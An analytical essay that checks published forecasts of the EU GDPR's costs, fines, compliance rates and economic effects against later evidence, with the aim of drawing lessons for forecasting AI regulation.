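# What forecasts of the GDPR's effects got right and wrong, and what they teach about forecasting AI regulation

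## The law, its forecasters and how their forecasts can be scored

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into national law in its own way. Unlike a directive, a regulation binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly. Between the first proposal in 2012 and the day the law took effect, governments, economists, consultants and campaigners published forecasts of what it would cost, how large the fines would be, which companies would gain and whether firms would innovate less. Many of those forecasts can now be compared with events, which is useful because people are making similar forecasts about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

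### What the law requires

The GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) defines personal data as any information about an identifiable living person, including location data and online identifiers. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with such data, from collecting it to destroying it. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

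A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and Article 6 lists six. The best known is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, which apply unless the person's own rights and interests outweigh them. Because this last basis is flexible, a forecaster who assumed that companies would need consent for everything would have overestimated the burden.

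Individuals can ask to see, correct or erase their data, restrict or object to its use, or move it to another service. The controller must normally respond within one month and cannot charge for doing so. After a data breach, the controller must notify the supervisory authority (the national regulator that enforces the law) within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, who oversees compliance and reports to top management. So must organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records.

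Fines come in two tiers. For violations of the rules on breach notices or data protection officers, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the basic principles, the legal bases or individuals' rights, it is €20 million or 4%. In both tiers, the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. Under Article 83, the authority must weigh gravity, intent, cooperation and other listed factors before setting the amount.

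### Six years from proposal to application

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is dated 25 January 2012. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD COM (2012) 11*, the official record of the bill, lists the later steps. Parliament adopted its first position on 12 March 2014. The Council, where national ministers sit, adopted its own more than two years later, on 8 April 2016. Parliament approved the Council's version six days later, the presidents of both institutions signed it on 27 April, and it was published on 4 May. The law entered into force that month, but under Article 99 it did not apply until 25 May 2018, which gave organisations two years to prepare.

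The text moved a good deal on the way. By the autumn of 2013 members of Parliament had tabled almost 4,000 amendments, according to a forum on the reform in the economic policy journal Intereconomics (2013). Three of the eventual changes matter a lot for anyone checking early forecasts:

| Provision | 2012 proposal | 2016 text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a breach to the regulator | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours where feasible, with an exception for low-risk breaches |
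| Private firms that need a data protection officer | Those with 250 or more employees, or whose core activity is monitoring people | Those whose core activity is large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data, whatever their headcount |
| Highest fine for a large company | 2% of annual turnover | 4% of worldwide annual turnover |

### Who made the forecasts

Nearly everyone who published a forecast had some stake in the outcome. Intereconomics introduced its forum by describing "frenzied lobbying" by corporations, industry groups, research centres and privacy campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic.

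The Commission had written the bill and wanted it passed. Its main argument was that replacing 28 laws with one would make life easier for business. A legal contributor to the forum thought this might be its strongest argument, because it had persuaded business groups to support the reform. A generous estimate of the savings therefore helped the Commission's case. National governments had to answer to domestic firms and fund regulators. The British Ministry of Justice complained to a parliamentary committee that the draft rules on sanctions looked "very prescriptive", but the same contributor replied that the draft required regulators to fit each fine to the individual case.

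Companies that depended on data had the opposite interest from the Commission's, and economists working for them had clients who would welcome a large cost estimate. Consultancies sold compliance advice, and fear of a law brings in customers. Academics had less money at stake, though a striking result is easier to publish than a dull one. Regulators stood to gain powers and staff. Their joint body at the time, the Article 29 Working Party, wanted the law to include a formula tying each authority's budget to its country's population.

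The people who would do the compliance work also made forecasts. On the day the law took effect, the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers and lawyers, published predictions from members at firms such as Citigroup, Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud. The GDPR had just made these members' expertise more valuable. Campaigners wanted strict enforcement, but not all of them judged the law quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reviewed the law's first seven months and concluded that it was too early to say what its effects would be, because everything would depend on how regulators enforced the law and against whom (EFF, 2018).

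A forecaster's stake in the answer suggests the likely direction of any error, but it does not make the forecast wrong.

### Four tests

A forecast of a law's effects can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another, so it helps to check separately whether it correctly predicted each effect's direction, approximate size, timing and mechanism.

A simulation that the economists Christensen and Etro described in the Intereconomics forum shows how the tests can give different results. With two colleagues, they estimated what each article of the draft law would cost small and medium-sized firms. They then put those costs into a model of the whole economy in which founders start a firm only if they expect enough profit to repay the cost of entry. They treated the data protection officer as a fixed cost, the same for small and large firms, and data management as a cost that grows with the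 amount of data a firm handles. In the simulation, the worst-hit sector was property and business services, where employment fell by 0.2 to 0.6% and the number of competing firms by 3 to 5%.

That forecast has a direction (down), a size (the two ranges) and a mechanism (fixed costs put off new firms). It has almost no timing, because it puts the losses in the "long run" without giving a date. Suppose the number of firms in the sector did fall by 4%, but because investors lost interest in online advertising. The forecast would be right about direction and size but wrong about mechanism. That error matters more for judging the next law than for judging the GDPR, because there is no particular reason to expect a forecaster who got the right number for the wrong reason to be right again.

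Checking only whether a forecast got the direction of change right is a weak test, because random guessing would be right half the time. The rival camps also did not always contradict each other. Mandel (2019), in *The Google GDPR Fine*, described a dispute between sceptics, who expected slower growth and innovation, and supporters, who expected more consumer trust and, as a result, European digital gains. Trust and growth are different quantities, so consumers could have become more trusting while start-ups became rarer, and each side could have claimed to be right.

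### Why scoring is hard

The most basic problem in scoring these forecasts is that many were based on a draft that later changed. Christensen and Etro counted the 24-hour breach notice among the heavy costs and built the officer requirement around the 250-employee threshold. The final law kept neither provision. If their numbers turn out too high, the model may be wrong, or the negotiators may have removed some of the cost. Changes could also make the law more threatening than the draft, as when the ceiling on fines doubled, though Christensen and Etro had left fines out of their calculations. A fair score leaves out any part of a forecast that depends on a clause that later changed.

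Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, and Pliauškaitė's *GDPR at 10* (2026) lists an earlier proposal from the same year to lighten record-keeping for smaller companies. If such changes are adopted, the 2016 text may not stay in force unamended for long enough to test the long-run forecasts made in 2013.

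Other forecasts are worded so vaguely that they are hard to prove wrong. Two days before the law began to apply, Fortune (2018) carried an estimate that compliance "could reach" $150 billion for American firms with more than 500 employees. The estimate scaled up a survey of 200 such firms by the consultancy PwC to the roughly 19,000 US firms of that size. In the survey, 68% of firms planned to spend between $1 million and $10 million, and another 9% planned to spend more. If every firm in the $1–10 million band spent the full $10 million, and every firm above it spent just over $10 million, the total would be about $146 billion. If the firms in the lower band spent only $1 million each, the total would be about $30 billion. The survey is consistent with both totals, and because Fortune said only "could reach", a final cost of $40 billion would not have contradicted it. "Up to 4% of turnover"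 has the same defect when people use it as a prediction, because it describes what the law permits and would stay true if no regulator ever fined anyone.

Some of the IAPP's predictions look more exact than they are. Brian Clayton, the chief privacy officer of the business services firm Conduent, expected regulators to be "inundated and overwhelmed" for 12 months, and people's requests for their own data to do the same to companies for 18 months. He gave exact periods but didn't say how many requests would count as inundation.

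Even when the forecast is clear and the text has not changed, there is a harder problem, which is that nobody can observe a Europe without the GDPR. A fall in investment after May 2018 might be partly due to the law, to interest rates or to chance. Economists usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law affects with the change over the same period in a similar group that it does not.

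Take an invented example. Founders in the EU start 1,000 software firms a month before the law and 940 after it, a fall of 60. In a similar region outside the EU the number goes from 1,000 to 980, a fall of 20. The method treats the outside region's fall as what would have happened in the EU anyway, and subtracts it:

(940 − 1,000) − (980 − 1,000) = −40

The estimated effect of the law is 40 fewer new firms a month. This estimate holds only if the number of new firms would have followed parallel trends in both regions without the law, and if the law did not affect the outside region.

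With the GDPR, the second half of that assumption is doubtful. Article 3 extends the law to organisations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Analysts at USITC, the US trade agency, singled out this reach as a difference from the old directive. Caution also spread beyond the organisations the law covered. On the first day, the *Los Angeles Times* shut out readers in the EU, although a writer for the IAPP doubted that the GDPR applied to the paper. A lawyer at the software company Autodesk predicted that businesses would build the GDPR's principles into their privacy programmes worldwide. Countries also left the unaffected group by passing similar laws, as EFF noted Brazil did within the year.

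In the example, if the GDPR itself caused 15 of the outside region's 20 lost firms, that region would have lost only 5 without the law, and so would the EU. The true effect in the EU would then be −55, so the method understates the damage. The method can also overstate the effect. If founders moved 10 firms a month from the EU to the outside region to escape the law, the outside count without the law would have been 970, and the true effect in the EU would be −30. Which error is larger depends on the market, so each study needs checking for both.

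A study that takes early 2018 as its baseline will also miss whatever firms had already changed by then. Companies could read the final text from May 2016, and PwC's respondents had their budgets ready before the law applied.

### A forecast with a number on it

Hardly any of the early forecasters gave probabilities for their predictions, and none of those in the IAPP's collection did. Without probabilities, nobody can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them will happen. Predictions worded with "might" or "I expect" can't be checked this way, however many there are.

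One exception was a question on Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts. *Will the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bite a big company?* (2018) opened on 23 August 2018 and closed on 15 March 2019. "Bite" is as vague as "overwhelmed", so such a question needs a resolution rule, which states what will count as a yes. Seventy people took part, the community's estimate was 87%, and the question resolved yes. On 21 January 2019, while the question was open, the French regulator CNIL fined Google €50 million, the first GDPR penalty for a major technology company according to *France Fines Google $57 Million For GDPR Violations* (Price, 2019).

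The 87% is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The question opened three months after the law began to apply, so the estimate was not *ex ante* (made before the law took effect), and complaints against Google and Facebook had been pending since the first day. The 87% also appears to be the estimate at closing time, seven weeks after the Google fine. Metaculus' baseline score, which averages over the life of a question, gives 0 to a forecaster who stays at 50% and 100 to one who is certain and right. A steady 87% would have scored about 80. The community scored 16, which suggests it was far less sure for much of the period. One question also cannot show whether the community was calibrated, since even a calibrated forecaster's 87% predictions should be wrong about one time in eight.

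Still, we can judge these forecasts only because the forecasters gave a number and a date. Later questions were more specific. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2022) asked whether CNIL would announce a fine against the facial recognition firm Clearview AI by 31 July 2022, and the crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance. Metaculus' *What will be the largest GDPR fine before 2031* (2024) asks for an amount in euros, so in January 2031 anyone will be able to work out how far off each forecaster was.

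## Rival estimates of the total cost: yearly savings or lost output

Forecasters working from the same draft of the GDPR disagreed about whether it would have a total cost at all. In January 2012 the Commission forecast that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year. By November the British government was forecasting a net cost of £100 million to £360 million a year for the UK alone. In March 2013 economists working for the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that the EU could lose as much as 3.9% of its GDP. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted, and a good part of the rest from their guesses about how many firms the law would affect.

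### How the Commission reached €2.3 billion

The calculation is in an annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), a staff paper that accompanied the bill. The staff used the Standard Cost Model, a method for estimating the cost of paperwork. It multiplies the hours a task takes by an hourly rate, the number of times each firm does the task, and the number of firms. The staff priced a lawyer's hour at €250 and a clerk's at €50. They covered only private firms, and only "information obligations", meaning duties to tell a regulator or an individual something.

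The staff began with the EU's 21 million companies. In a survey of 383 small firms, 36% had a privacy page on their website and 48% had at some time told people how the firm used their data. The staff took the midpoint, 42%, as the share of companies that actually bore the costs of the old directive, which gave 8.8 million firms. They then estimated how many of these had to follow more than one country's data protection law. Surveys of retailers suggested that 21% sold to consumers in another EU country, and the staff assumed that half of those also had a branch or agent there. That left 926,272 firms.

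For each extra country, the staff allowed such a firm €2,500 for lawyers, €2,000 for translation and €500 for clerical work. They assumed that the expense came round every five years, so it averaged €1,000 a year. Most of the cross-border sellers in the survey were active in at least four other countries. Counting those firms as having exactly four, and the firms with "two or three" as having two, reproduces the Commission's total to the euro:

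(88,217 × 1 + 264,649 × 2 + 573,407 × 4) × €1,000 = €2,911,143,000

This €2.9 billion was the estimated yearly cost of having a different law in each member state. It made up more than half of the €5.26 billion that the staff estimated for all paperwork under the directive. Nearly all the rest, €2.2 billion, was the cost of informing individuals, and works out at €250 a year for each of the 8.8 million firms. (The hours given in the annex actually come to €350 a firm, which would have put the baseline at about €6.1 billion.)

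The staff assumed that a single regulation would remove the whole €2.9 billion, together with the €130 million a year that firms spent on notifying regulators of their data processing. Against these savings they set three new burdens. The annex gives enough of the inputs to rebuild the sum:

| Change under the proposed law | Effect on firms' yearly costs (€ million) |
|---|---|
| National differences disappear | −2,911 |
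| The general duty to notify regulators ends | −130 |
| Firms must be able to show that they comply (four clerical hours every three years) | +582 |
| Firms must give individuals clearer information (two clerical hours, once) | +176 or +882 |
| Firms in all sectors must report data breaches (1,000 extra reports at €20,000 each) | +20 |
| Net change | −2,262 or −1,557 |

The main text of the Commission's paper and the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) both give a saving of €2.3 billion, but the annex concludes with €1.56 billion. The difference probably comes from how they count the one-off cost of rewriting privacy information, an expected €882 million. That cost is €176 million a year if it is spread over five years, which leaves a net saving of €2.26 billion. If it all falls in one year, that year's saving is €1.56 billion. Spreading the cost is reasonable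 for a yearly average, but a minister who read only the summary would not have learned that the first year's saving might be nearly a third smaller.

The forecast saving left out much of the law's likely cost. The staff estimated separately what large companies would pay for data protection officers. If all 40,000 had to hire one at €80,000 a year, the bill would be €3.2 billion, more than the forecast saving. The staff thought 90% already had somebody doing the job, which reduced the estimate to €320 million. They also priced three examples of the new impact assessments for risky projects, from €14,000 for a small one to €149,000 for a large one, but gave no total because they didn't know how many firms would need to do them. They gave no total for new software or public bodies' costs either.

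The staff also raised the estimate of savings by treating every hour in the model as a burden caused by the law, as if no firm would have explained its use of data to customers unless the law required it.

In *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011), its opinion on an earlier draft, the European Commission's Impact Assessment Board asked for a clear and robust basis for the estimates of costs and benefits. In response, the staff reworked all the paperwork calculations, which produced the sum above.

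The Commission was right about how the smaller saving would arise, since the final law did end the general duty to notify regulators. The assumption behind the larger saving was too strong, because the GDPR still lets member states set some of their own rules. Article 8 lets each state choose the age, from 13 to 16, at which a child can consent to an online service. Article 9 lets states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, and Article 88 lets them make their own rules for employees' data. A retailer with staff in five countries may still need legal advice in all five, though on fewer questions than before.

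The size of the saving is much harder to check, because few firms knew what they had been spending on data protection. In a survey summarised in the law firm CMS's *General Data Protection Regulation impact on UK businesses*, 82% of respondents could not put a figure on their current spending.

### The British objection

The UK Ministry of Justice wanted a directive instead of a regulation, so that member states would keep some flexibility. It received 143 responses when it asked for evidence on the Commission's proposals, according to its *Call for Evidence on the European Commission's data protection proposals* (2012). Businesses worried about extra burdens, while members of the public mostly welcomed stronger rights.

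The ministry's November 2012 assessment put the UK's gain from the reform at £150 million in the first year and the cost at £370 million, according to Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ*. The range of £100 million to £360 million allows for uncertainty around the net cost of £220 million. It also covers public bodies and charities, according to Out-Law News' *Businesses would face extra costs, not make savings from data protection reforms*, so it applies to a wider group than the Commission's estimate.

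The most damaging criticism concerned the 926,272 firms. The ministry pointed out that the EU had only 42,000 large businesses, and cited evidence from the Federation of Small Businesses, a lobby group, that smaller ones were less likely to pay for advice on several countries' laws. The Commission's numbers were weak here because one of its two surveys of cross-border sellers had left out firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up about 92% of EU businesses, and the staff applied the result to them anyway.

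If only the 42,000 large firms paid these costs, and each operated in four extra countries, a single law would save them €168 million a year instead of €2.9 billion. With every other figure in the table unchanged, the reform would then cost businesses about €480 million a year. The forecast changes from a saving to a cost when the number of affected firms falls below roughly 206,000, which is 22% of the Commission's figure. The ministry had not shown that the true number was that low, since "less likely" doesn't mean "never". But the Commission's forecast of a saving depended on the number being higher, which it hadn't shown either.

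The Commission's estimate for data breaches was further off. Its staff had started from the 319 breaches reported to the British regulator in 2008–09, when the directive did not require reporting, and concluded that the new duty to report would produce only 1,000 extra reports a year across the EU. The ministry cited survey evidence that 45% of large British companies and 11% of small ones had at least one breach a year, and estimated that reporting would cost £30 million to £130 million in the UK alone.

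The Commission could have seen from its own survey that 1,000 a year was too low. Of the 383 small firms, 27 said that somebody had lost, stolen or misused personal data they held. The same share of 8.8 million firms would be about 620,000. The question set no time limit, and the final law doesn't require firms to report low-risk breaches, but neither makes 1,000 a year plausible. The estimate of €20,000 a report was probably too high. Only 12 firms in the survey gave a cost for informing the people affected by a breach, and none put it above €5,000.

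Changes to the text of the GDPR suggest that the ministry's own total was too high for the law as adopted, even if it was fair to the draft. The largest item in the UK Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013) is the cost of data protection officers for about 42,000 small British firms, put at £30 million to £180 million a year depending on the officers' hours. The final law narrowed the duty to appoint an officer, exempting many of those firms. The ministry also expected people to make 25–40% more requests to see their data once companies could no longer charge a fee, costing the 4,600 businesses that received the most requests £12 million to £37 million a year. The GDPR did make those requests free.

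An estimate by SIRA Consulting, a Dutch consultancy, shows how the Commission and its critics could both have been partly right. SIRA separated "administrative burdens", the cost of supplying information that the law requires, from "compliance costs", the cost of doing everything else it requires. It expected administrative burdens on Dutch businesses to fall from €1.7 million to €1.5 million, so a forecast that counted only those would have shown a small saving. But it expected compliance costs to rise from €71 million to between €1.1 billion and €1.5 billion.

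SIRA's range is wide because of one clause, the duty to keep records of data processing. Nobody could yet say how detailed those records would have to be.

### A trade model and its three scenarios

The Commission and the British ministry had both added up costs firm by firm. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2013) estimated the effect on the whole economy if those costs hindered trade. They worked at the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank in Brussels, and wrote their study, *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right*, for the US Chamber of Commerce.

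The economists used GTAP, a standard model of world trade. It describes each region's industries, what they buy from each other and what households consume, and finds the prices at which supply matches demand everywhere. To make a forecast, economists raise the cost of some activity, solve the model again and calculate the difference between the two solutions. This forecast treated data protection rules as "sand in the wheels" of trade, meaning an extra cost that is pure waste, unlike a tariff, which raises prices but gives the government revenue.

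In the mildest scenario, American firms selling services to the EU bore the same costs as European firms, which Bauer and colleagues took from the Commission's and the ministry's figures. These costs raised the price of American services by at most 0.59%. EU GDP fell by 0.4 to 0.7%. Almost all of that fall came from the burden on EU firms, since extending the rules to American firms made no further difference.

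This is a surprisingly large loss for such small inputs. Elsewhere in the study, a 1% fall in GDP corresponds to a loss of about €100 billion to consumers, so a fall of 0.4 to 0.7% would mean a loss of roughly €40 billion to €70 billion. The ministry's gross cost of £370 million was for an economy about a sixth the size of the EU's, so the equivalent for the whole EU is less than €3 billion. For the model's result to hold, each euro of compliance cost would have to reduce output by more than ten euros.

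Bauer and colleagues also accepted that harmonisation might cut costs and that safer data might attract consumers, but their scenario left out both because their subject was external trade. That is reasonable in a study of trade, but less so when the result is presented as the law's effect on GDP. They calculated that harmonisation would have to save at least €9.5 billion to offset the losses, about four times what the Commission had forecast.

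The scenario that got more attention assumed that companies could no longer use the usual legal arrangements for sending personal data abroad. These were model contract clauses approved by the EU, "binding corporate rules" within a multinational group, and Safe Harbor, a scheme under which American companies promised to follow European standards. Without them, foreign suppliers would have to process European data in the EU, where they would pay more for skilled labour. Bauer and colleagues estimated the effect on prices by multiplying data processing's share of each industry's inputs by the difference in labour costs. For American transport services, the share was 58% and the difference 25 to 35%, so prices would rise by 14 to 20%.

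The result was an estimated fall in EU GDP of 0.8 to 1.3% and a loss of up to €1,041 a year for a household of four. The estimate depends heavily on those input shares. A 58% share for data processing is hard to believe in an industry that also pays for vehicles, fuel and drivers.

More importantly, most of the premise did not come true. Articles 46 and 47 of the GDPR expressly keep both contract clauses and binding corporate rules. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor in 2020, but the first ruling applied the old directive. The 2020 ruling upheld the contract clauses, though it told companies to check that the data would be protected in the destination country. The model estimated the cost of a complete stop in transfers to the US, but transfers continued, though they became legally riskier and more expensive to arrange.

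The worst scenario added a "right to be forgotten", which would require companies to delete all of a person's data on request. Bauer and colleagues started from another study's estimates that this could cost £110,000 for a company serving retailers and £500,000 for a global data processor. They reported a total of €9 billion to €41 billion for the EU's 82,000 data processors, which equals the two amounts multiplied by 82,000, with the pounds relabelled as euros. The upper total therefore treats every processor in the EU as a global one. They then modelled the right as lower productivity across the service industries and estimated that EU GDP would fall by 1.5 to 3.9%.

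They also repeated the EU network security agency's view that full implementation was "technically impossible", so the 3.9% is the estimated cost of a rule they didn't think anyone could carry out. Parliament and the Council did not enact it in that form. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for free expression, legal obligations and several other purposes. A company that has made the data public must take "reasonable steps" to tell others who hold it, taking account of the available technology and the cost.

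Two further errors made the losses look larger or more certain than the model could justify. Bauer and colleagues described the bill as requiring explicit consent before any use of personal data, although consent is only one of six legal bases in the final law. They also subtracted the whole fall in GDP from the growth forecasts for both 2013 and 2014, and wrote that the effect would apply "year to year". But a model that compares two states of the economy gives a lasting gap between them. If GDP ends up 1.3% lower, growth falls once, and the economy can then grow at its old rate from the lower level.

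They warned that "it is close to impossible to do the subject justice in quantitative estimates". Their scenarios were conditional forecasts, and the two severe ones went wrong mainly because the condition they assumed did not occur. Anyone who quoted "up to 3.9% of GDP" without that condition was making a different and much worse forecast.

### A cost per small firm, and £47 billion

Christensen and Etro's simulation, described earlier, in which new costs deter new firms, relied on an estimate of what the law would cost each firm. They made that estimate in a longer paper funded by Google, *The Impact of the Data Protection Regulation in the E.U* (Christensen, Colciago and colleagues, 2013). The paper went through the draft law article by article and put the cost to the average small or medium-sized firm at €3,000 to €7,200 a year, depending on its industry, or 16 to 40% of its yearly IT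 budget.

Rival forecasters often began with the Commission's figures and changed the ones they found unconvincing. For small firms that needed a data protection officer, the Commission had allowed four hours of an outside contractor's time a year. Christensen and colleagues thought that training staff, reviewing systems and investigating breaches would take at least 100 hours. Their figure was surely closer to the truth, since nobody can oversee a firm's handling of sensitive data in four hours a year.

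Their estimate for record-keeping was more arbitrary. A British survey had found that 67% of small organisations already had a written policy on information security. Christensen and colleagues took that as the share that already kept adequate records, and assumed that each of the others would need half of an employee who cost €50,000 a year:

(1 − 0.67) × ½ × €50,000 = €8,250

This is the average across all small and medium-sized firms, including the two thirds that would pay nothing. They gave no source for the assumption of half an employee. (For firms with fewer than ten employees, they assumed an eighth.) If they had assumed a tenth instead of a half, the average would be €1,650. They estimated that officers and records together would cost €1.7 billion a year in the five industries they studied. The Commission's estimate, which covered only small firms' officers, was €9.8 million.

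They had the opposite problem to the Commission's when estimating breaches. They took a figure from a security survey of 14 breaches a year for a typical small firm that processes data. At that rate, the 8.8 million firms the Commission counted would have more than 120 million breaches a year. But the survey covered information security in general, and the law would not apply to a computer virus that never touched personal data.

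The estimated costs of restricting targeted advertising came from the Direct Marketing Association, the British trade body for the companies with most to lose. In its 2012 survey, 22% of firms expected the law to cost them an average of just over £76,000 each, or 11% of their turnover. The association scaled this up to £47 billion for all UK businesses. Dividing £47 billion by £76,000 gives about 620,000 firms, which is 22% of 2.8 million. So the association seems to have assumed that the few hundred firms in a survey about direct marketing were typical of all British businesses.

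The association's estimate of £47 billion is about 130 times the top of the British government's range. Part of the difference arises because the association asked firms what they feared losing, and sales lost by one firm often go to another. If a shop can no longer target its advertisements so precisely, some of its customers will buy from a competitor, so the economy loses much less than the shop does.

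The respondents were partly right about the law. They worried that it would treat internet addresses as personal data, and the GDPR does cover online identifiers. But firms that expected to lose direct marketing altogether were estimating the cost of a stricter law than the one that passed. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, so a company can sometimes do it without consent, as long as it stops when a person objects.

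Christensen and colleagues used this survey twice. First, they rounded the 22% down to 20%, multiplied it by £76,000 converted to euros, and allowed for the 11% of small firms that sold online. In an industry where every firm was exposed, that comes to about €2,070 a firm, a large part of a total of €3,000 to €7,200. They then defended their high estimate for officers and records by pointing out that it was closer to "what businesses believe" than the Commission's was. Their evidence for that belief was the same £47 billion, which already fed into their total, so the agreement is a weak check.

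They did count some savings, including €50,000 for a firm that could transfer data more easily under binding corporate rules. Their estimate is more balanced than the trade body's, but most of it rests on staff hours they assumed and losses reported by worried firms.

### What firms did after 2018

Later studies have mostly measured firms instead of whole economies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones before and after the law took effect. The EU firms came to store less data and do less computing than the American firms, which is consistent with the law making data more expensive to hold. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies by their exposure to the EU market and found that more exposed companies lost profits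 and, to a smaller extent, sales.

These results support the critics on the direction of the effect and are hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the reform would pay for itself, at least for the firms in the two samples. They are much weaker evidence about total cost. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, so some of the fall in storage was intended. A firm that moved data from the cloud to its own machines would also appear to have cut its storage. And a fall in profits measures what the law cost a company's owners, but not what people gained from better security or from having fewer strangers hold their data. The 2012 forecasters did not count such benefits either. The Commission listed consumer trust as a benefit but never put a value on it, and Bauer and colleagues left it out.

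The French regulator CNIL concluded in 2025 that nobody can yet measure the GDPR's effect on GDP convincingly. CNIL enforces the law and so has an interest in not finding that it harmed the French economy, but the difficulty is real, because even a loss of 0.5% of GDP would be small compared with the swings the pandemic caused in 2020 and 2021. So although the premises and arithmetic of Bauer and colleagues' forecasts can be criticized, their mildest forecast, a loss of 0.4 to 0.7%, has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

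In 2025 the Commission proposed to lighten record-keeping for smaller companies, a duty that SIRA had found very hard to price. Article 30 of the GDPR already exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless they use personal data more than occasionally, as any firm with a payroll or a customer list does. In 2012 the Commission's staff had expected that showing compliance would cost the average firm about €66 a year.

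## Forecasts of how many firms would comply

In a press release of 3 May 2017, the research and advisory company Gartner (2017) predicted that more than half of the companies affected by the GDPR would not be in full compliance by the end of 2018, seven months after the law began to apply. Most of the cost forecasts, by contrast, assumed that firms would obey the law.

This forecast gave a threshold and a date, so it could be proved wrong. But Gartner didn't explain how it had reached the number, how confident it was, or what it would count as full compliance. Gartner also had advice to sell, and the same release set out five priorities for companies and pointed readers to a report for Gartner's clients and to its conferences.

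### What firms expected and what they later reported

Firms were more optimistic than Gartner about their own compliance. In February 2018 the Ponemon Institute, a research company, surveyed 1,003 people who worked in IT, law, compliance or privacy at American and European organisations. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery sponsored the survey. According to the institute's *The Race to GDPR* (2018), 52% expected their organisation to comply by 25 May, 40% expected it to comply later and 8% didn't know. Taken literally, this contradicts Gartner's forecast, because if 52% complied in May and remained compliant, at most 48% could have been non-compliant in December.

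The respondents don't seem to have been sure of that answer, since only 26% rated their confidence in meeting the deadline at 7 or more out of 10. Ponemon also got only 1,003 responses from the 29,674 people it approached, and people at well-prepared firms may have been more likely to reply. MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) reported the result as 60% of companies being ready, which counts everyone who didn't know as a yes. Ponemon's survey was one of four readiness surveys published in the first three days of that week, and their results differed. The consultancy Capgemini's survey, conducted that March and April, found that 78% expected to be ready.

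Capgemini surveyed firms again in June 2019, six months after the date in Gartner's forecast, and its *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019) put the share that had achieved compliance at 28%. Before that date, the IAPP (2018) surveyed 550 in-house privacy staff with the accountancy firm EY, and 56% said their organisations did not yet comply, while 19% said they never fully would. If these respondents were right about their employers, Gartner was right too. The main evidence against Gartner's forecast is another forecast, from a June 2018 survey by the privacy software company TrustArc. Only 20% of the 600 respondents believed that they complied, but nearly three quarters expected to by the end of the year, according to MarTech's *TrustArc Survey*.

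The surveys agree much less about how many firms complied. In 2019 the share reporting full compliance was 28% in Capgemini's survey and 9% in the IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019). It was above 40% for Western companies in a repeat of the McDermott survey, summarised in the IAPP's *Assessing GDPR progress in the EU, U.S., China and Japan* (2019). Conventus Law (2018) reported that the IAPP's figure had been 44% a year earlier. Firms are unlikely to have dismantled their privacy programmes that fast, so either the question or the respondents' idea of compliance had probably changed.

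### Why full compliance is hard to measure

A firm complies fully only if it meets every duty that applies to it, and this makes the forecast easier than it looks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm has 20 duties and a 95% chance of meeting each one. If the failures are independent of each other, its chance of meeting them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two thirds of such firms would fall short. (If the same careless 5% of firms failed at everything, the other 95% would comply fully.) A forecaster could therefore think well of companies, know little about the GDPR and still expect most of them to miss something.

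No one routinely judges whether a whole company complies, either. A firm that relies on "legitimate interests", for instance, can't be certain that it struck the right balance until a regulator or a court has reviewed it. Survey respondents are guessing what that judgment would be. Those who know the law best may well give the most pessimistic answers, which would help explain the 9%.

### What audits of consent notices found

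Researchers seeking firmer evidence than self-reports have often audited cookie notices, because software can check thousands of websites in the same way. Cookies are small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser, often to track what that person does online. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires sites to ask before storing non-essential cookies, but the GDPR sets the standard for valid consent. Because these audits test only one duty, they can show that a firm is not fully compliant but can't confirm that it is.

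In September 2019, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). They analysed 680 whose consent notices came from one of five leading suppliers, and checked each for three things: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, such as clicking a button; refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything; and no optional box was ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests. Nouwens and colleagues called that a maximum because they hadn't checked the wording of the notices or the colour and size of the buttons.

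The second test accounted for most of the failures, because only 12.6% of the sites let visitors refuse everything as easily as accept it. Websites had a motive to make refusing harder. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Gartner's press release also made a less noticed prediction, that "prechecked boxes and implied consent will be largely in the past". Sixteen months after the law took effect, 56.2% of the sites still ticked optional boxes in advance, and 32.5% still treated something like scrolling or simply visiting the page as consent. Gartner expected most firms to fall short, but it was too optimistic about one of the easiest failures to spot.

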